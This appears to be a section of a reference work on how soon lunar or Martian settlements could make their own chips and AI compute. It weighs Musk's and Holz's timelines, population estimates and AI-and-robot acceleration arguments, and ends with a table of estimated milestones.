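Fortune (2026) reported the last promise from SpaceX's prospectus, and Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) reports that the company kept it. That promise covered the next few months and a rocket that was already flying. The same prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for AI satellites, and SpaceX now hopes to launch one in 2027, so its dates sometimes move earlier.

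Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years". Delays on distant goals may be longer. Falcon Heavy took nearly seven years instead of the promised two, more than three times as long. If the lunar city Musk promised in under ten years were delayed in the same proportion, it would be built around 2060. One rocket is weak evidence for a general rule, but Musk's Mars plans have slipped even further. Tesla's own lawyers have argued in court that Musk's exaggerations are "corporate puffery", according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026).

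### Forecasts with dates

In 2016 Musk said that a self-sustaining civilisation of a million people on Mars would take 40 to 100 years from the first ships. In September 2024 he shortened this to about 20 years. In February 2026 he put the Moon first, writing that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" there in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts "self-growing city" with the cautious wording of the filing. Zimmerman's *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (2026) adds that Musk hopes to start sending material to Mars within seven years.

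"Self-growing" probably means only that a city's factories make more factories, which could be true even if every controller and processor came from Texas.

In September 2026, David Holz, founder of the image-generator company Midjourney, published a calculation of how fast industry on the Moon could grow, according to Minfin. He assumes a small industrial seed there in 2030 that doubles its output every twelve months. By 2064 it would use as much power as falls on a planet, and by 2098 as much as a star gives off. Musk replied that growth would be much faster until physical limits slowed it.

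Halving Holz's end point of 4 × 10²⁶ watts 68 times gives a seed of about 1.4 megawatts, close to the 1.7 megawatts of NASA's 1980 factory design. An industry on this curve would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a leading fab, in about 2036. It would reach 13 gigawatts, SpaceX's target for Earth at the end of 2027, in about 2043. The calculation assumes that nothing interrupts the doubling. An industry would stop growing if it needed even one kind of machine that it could neither make nor import, however much sunlight it had.

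In Metzger and colleagues' model, it takes 12 to 20 years to build an industry that imports nothing. Metzger's later paper gives a range of two to four decades. Nobody has paid for even the first set of machines, so the dates in the table assume a 2030 start.

| Forecast | Date | Source of the AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, lunar city | Before 2036 | Earth, under SpaceX's plan |
| Musk, Martian city | 2046 or later | Not stated |
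| Holz | 100 megawatts in 2036, 13 gigawatts in 2043 | Not modelled |
| Metzger and colleagues | 2042 to 2050 | Not modelled, simple control chips made locally |
| Metzger's later paper | 2050 to 2070 | Not modelled |

None of these forecasts gives a date for AI processors made beyond Earth.

### How many people a chip industry needs

In *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018), the physicist Casey Handmer treats labour as the scarcest resource on Mars, so a city should make heavy, simple goods first and keep importing light, complicated ones. Chips are among the lightest and most complicated goods, so they would be among the last a city made for itself. The book sets out a strategy for a large, growing city, and any date for local chip-making depends on how quickly ships can deliver people and machines.

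Estimates of the smallest viable population differ by a factor of millions because they assume different levels of resupply and technology. A team at George Mason University simulated a Martian mining base in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) and found that 22 people could keep it going with regular supplies from Earth. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that 110 people could survive without supplies, by comparing the hours settlers could work with the hours they would need to make everything they used. Larger groups do better because more people can share a furnace or greenhouse. But Salotti's 110 settlers would live with simple technology, and they would neither need a lithography machine nor be able to make one.

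In his essay *Insufficient Data* (2010), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining present-day technology takes at least 100 million people and perhaps as many as a billion. He counted the specialists behind each product, the teachers who train them and everyone who feeds and houses them.

No country on Earth, large or small, makes advanced chips entirely on its own. Taiwan makes the best chips with about 23 million people, but its fabs run on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. China, with 1.4 billion people, has not replaced those machines after eight years of pressure.

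However, countries trade because it is cheaper than making everything themselves, so today's supply chain employs more people than a determined settlement would need. Stross also assumed that people do the work. If machines could do most of it, a settlement's population would be a poor guide to whether it could be self-sufficient.

### Would AI and robots bring the dates forward?

The argument for an early date has four premises:

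- Robots can supply the labour that a settlement lacks.
- AI can acquire the tacit knowledge of experienced chipmakers.
- AI can design a fab that needs far fewer kinds of machine.
- Robots can then build everything quickly.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the most developed recent version of this argument, although it is about Earth. It describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers and could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then build more robot factories and could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

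The premise about labour is the strongest of the four. Pods already carry wafers through a modern fab without human help, and much of the remaining work is maintenance. Replacing the 3,000 people at TSMC's Arizona site one for one with 60-kilogram robots would take 180 tonnes of robots, the mass of one EUV machine. The robots would not need air or food and could work through the night.

Installing machines is harder for robots. ASML sent 250 engineers to assemble its first High-NA system, and much of that work depends on judgement as well as dexterity. Robots also need motors, gears, cameras and chips, which add to the parts a settlement has to import or make. A fair test would be to run and repair a fab on Earth for a year with nobody inside, which no one has done.

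Tacit knowledge is a less certain premise because robots, unlike people, can pass on a learned skill by copying a file. A company could train robots in a fab on Earth and send the result to the Moon by radio. Musk's companies plan to build both robots and a chip factory, so they would be well placed to collect the training data.

Acquiring the knowledge in the first place still takes experiments. A wafer spends months in a leading fab, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to learn whether the finished chips are better. If a new process needed twenty consecutive full rounds of trial and correction, at three months each, it would take five years however clever the engineer was. AI could reduce the number of rounds by running simulations, testing many variations at once and using small test patterns that give results in days, but it could not make the films grow much faster.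 A lunar fab would also have its own problems, such as mirrors that shift in weaker gravity, which data from Earth would not fully cover.

There is some evidence that a much simpler fab could work, but only for crude chips. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has developed a "minimal fab" whose machines are about 30 centimetres wide and process wafers the size of a fingertip, one at a time, without a clean room or masks. The chip features it makes measure about a thousandth of a millimetre or somewhat less, which was normal in the 1980s and 1990s. A settlement could use such a line to make controllers for pumps and motors, but not AI processors.

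The American startup Substrate announced in 2025 that it had printed very fine patterns with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It claims to match ASML's newest machines but has not yet shown a working processor. If X-ray lithography succeeds, it might replace the most complicated machine in a fab, but the fab would still need its hundred other machines.

Any simple fab for advanced chips would be very valuable on Earth, so it would almost certainly appear there first. China and every other country under export controls would want one, so the controls would fail on Earth before they failed on the Moon.

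The speed of building depends on how quickly the industry doubles. The time it needs is

T = d × log₂(target ÷ start)

where d is the doubling time. An industry of 100 tonnes that wanted to reach 12 million tonnes, the size at which its own control chips would weigh as much as a minimal fab, would need about 17 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time from 100 tonnes to 12 million |
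|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Growth of the solar industry on Earth in recent decades | 51 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories, Holz's model | 17 years |
| 3 months | Illustration of much better robots | 4 years |

Solar power is one of the fastest-growing heavy industries ever, and it could buy what it needed from the whole world economy. The case for yearly doubling rests on what robots could do, and nobody has observed an industry that makes its own machines growing that fast. Davidson and Hadshar also start from an economy that already has every kind of factory. A small lunar site would start with only a few kinds, and growth alone would not add the others.

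Together, the premises support a large reduction in the time that human skill and labour now take. If AI becomes as good at engineering as the best people, and robots become as good at manual work, a task that took China twelve years might take four or five. The premises don't support making frontier chips within a couple of years of landing, because too many of the steps are physical trials that have to be done one after another.

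### Growth would probably fill Earth first

Even if every premise is true, the robots would have little reason to begin on the Moon. Earth already has suppliers, ports, air, water and a power grid. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, while the planet absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If Earth's industry doubled every year, it would take about six years to use 1% of that sunlight. Holz's lunar seed, growing at the same rate, would take about 24 years to reach the world's current energy use.

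Earth's head start is a factor of about 15 million, so a lunar industry could catch up only by growing faster for many years, or after growth on Earth had slowed. It would have the advantage of sunlight uninterrupted by night or cloud.

Neighbours and regulators could slow chip-making on Earth. Jalopnik reported outrage at a public hearing in Grimes County over the plan to draw water from a reservoir for Terafab and power the plant with gas generators. The county still exempted the project from property tax in return for fixed payments. SpaceX cites limited resources on Earth as a reason for using the Moon. Local opposition may lead some companies to consider building in space, but so far it has mostly changed where on Earth they build.

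If governments seriously agreed to stop the growth of AI on Earth, the cost comparison between Texas and the Moon would no longer matter to a company that refused to stop and had already landed the machines and chips it needed.

### A ladder of milestones

The dates below are this reference's estimates, not forecasts by any of the people or companies above. They are for the first site on the Moon to reach each step. A Martian site would probably be a decade or more behind, except perhaps in the AI-accelerated case, and an orbital site could not advance through these steps without materials from the Moon or an asteroid.

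The slow case assumes that SpaceX's and NASA's dates slip about as badly as Falcon Heavy's did and that importing chips remains cheaper. The middle case assumes regular lunar cargo flights in the 2030s, gradual improvement in robots, and a government or company willing to pay for a fab as protection against an embargo. The AI-accelerated case assumes that by the early 2030s AI can do most engineering and robots most manual work, and that someone chooses to use them on the Moon.

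| Milestone | Evidence today | Slow | Middle | AI-accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels from regolith, at least a megawatt | Cells made on Earth from simulant | 2050–2065 | 2037–2047 | 2032–2036 |
| Satellite bodies and radiators, with imported chips | Company plans, small printed metal parts in orbit | 2060–2080 | 2042–2055 | 2034–2040 |
| Older chips (28 nm or coarser) on imported machines | Single steps tested in orbit, no working chip | After 2090, or never | 2055–2080 | 2037–2047 |
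| Older chips on locally made machines, with local parts and materials | None beyond Earth; China has almost done it on Earth for its coarsest layers | Not this century | 2085–2120 | 2042–2060 |
| Frontier compute without imports, equal to a million B200s | None | Not this century | After 2100 | 2045–2065 |

Solar panels come first in every case because Blue Origin has already made solar cells from simulated lunar soil and NASA expects to have power and cargo systems on the Moon by 2032. The middle case allows another five to fifteen years for adapting to real lunar soil and lunar nights, and for ordinary delays. Satellite bodies need more kinds of metal parts but no new science, so they follow within about a decade.

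The middle case has a long gap before the first chips because making them requires a motive as well as the technology. A fab would save no freight until the site was enormous, so somebody has to want independence for its own sake. If nobody does, the slow column's "never" is correct even if robots become very good.

The step to locally made machines takes 30 to 40 years in the middle case. China, with an entire industrial economy, has needed more than twenty years of work on lithography to produce a handful of immersion DUV machines. The AI-accelerated case shortens the step to between five and thirteen years. That estimate is the most speculative in the table, and it depends on AI learning to make optics, bearings and pure chemicals in a place where nobody has made them before.

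Frontier compute follows fairly soon after that, because a site with its own supply of older chips can accumulate them over several years, though a shortage of fast memory could delay it. These dates are for frontier compute in the absolute sense, meaning a fixed amount.

The table gives no dates for the relative sense, because they depend on how fast production on Earth grows. In the AI-accelerated case, factories on Earth would be expanding with the same kinds of robots from a far larger base, so a lunar site that reached a million B200s in 2050 might have a tiny fraction of the compute that the largest developers on Earth were using by then.
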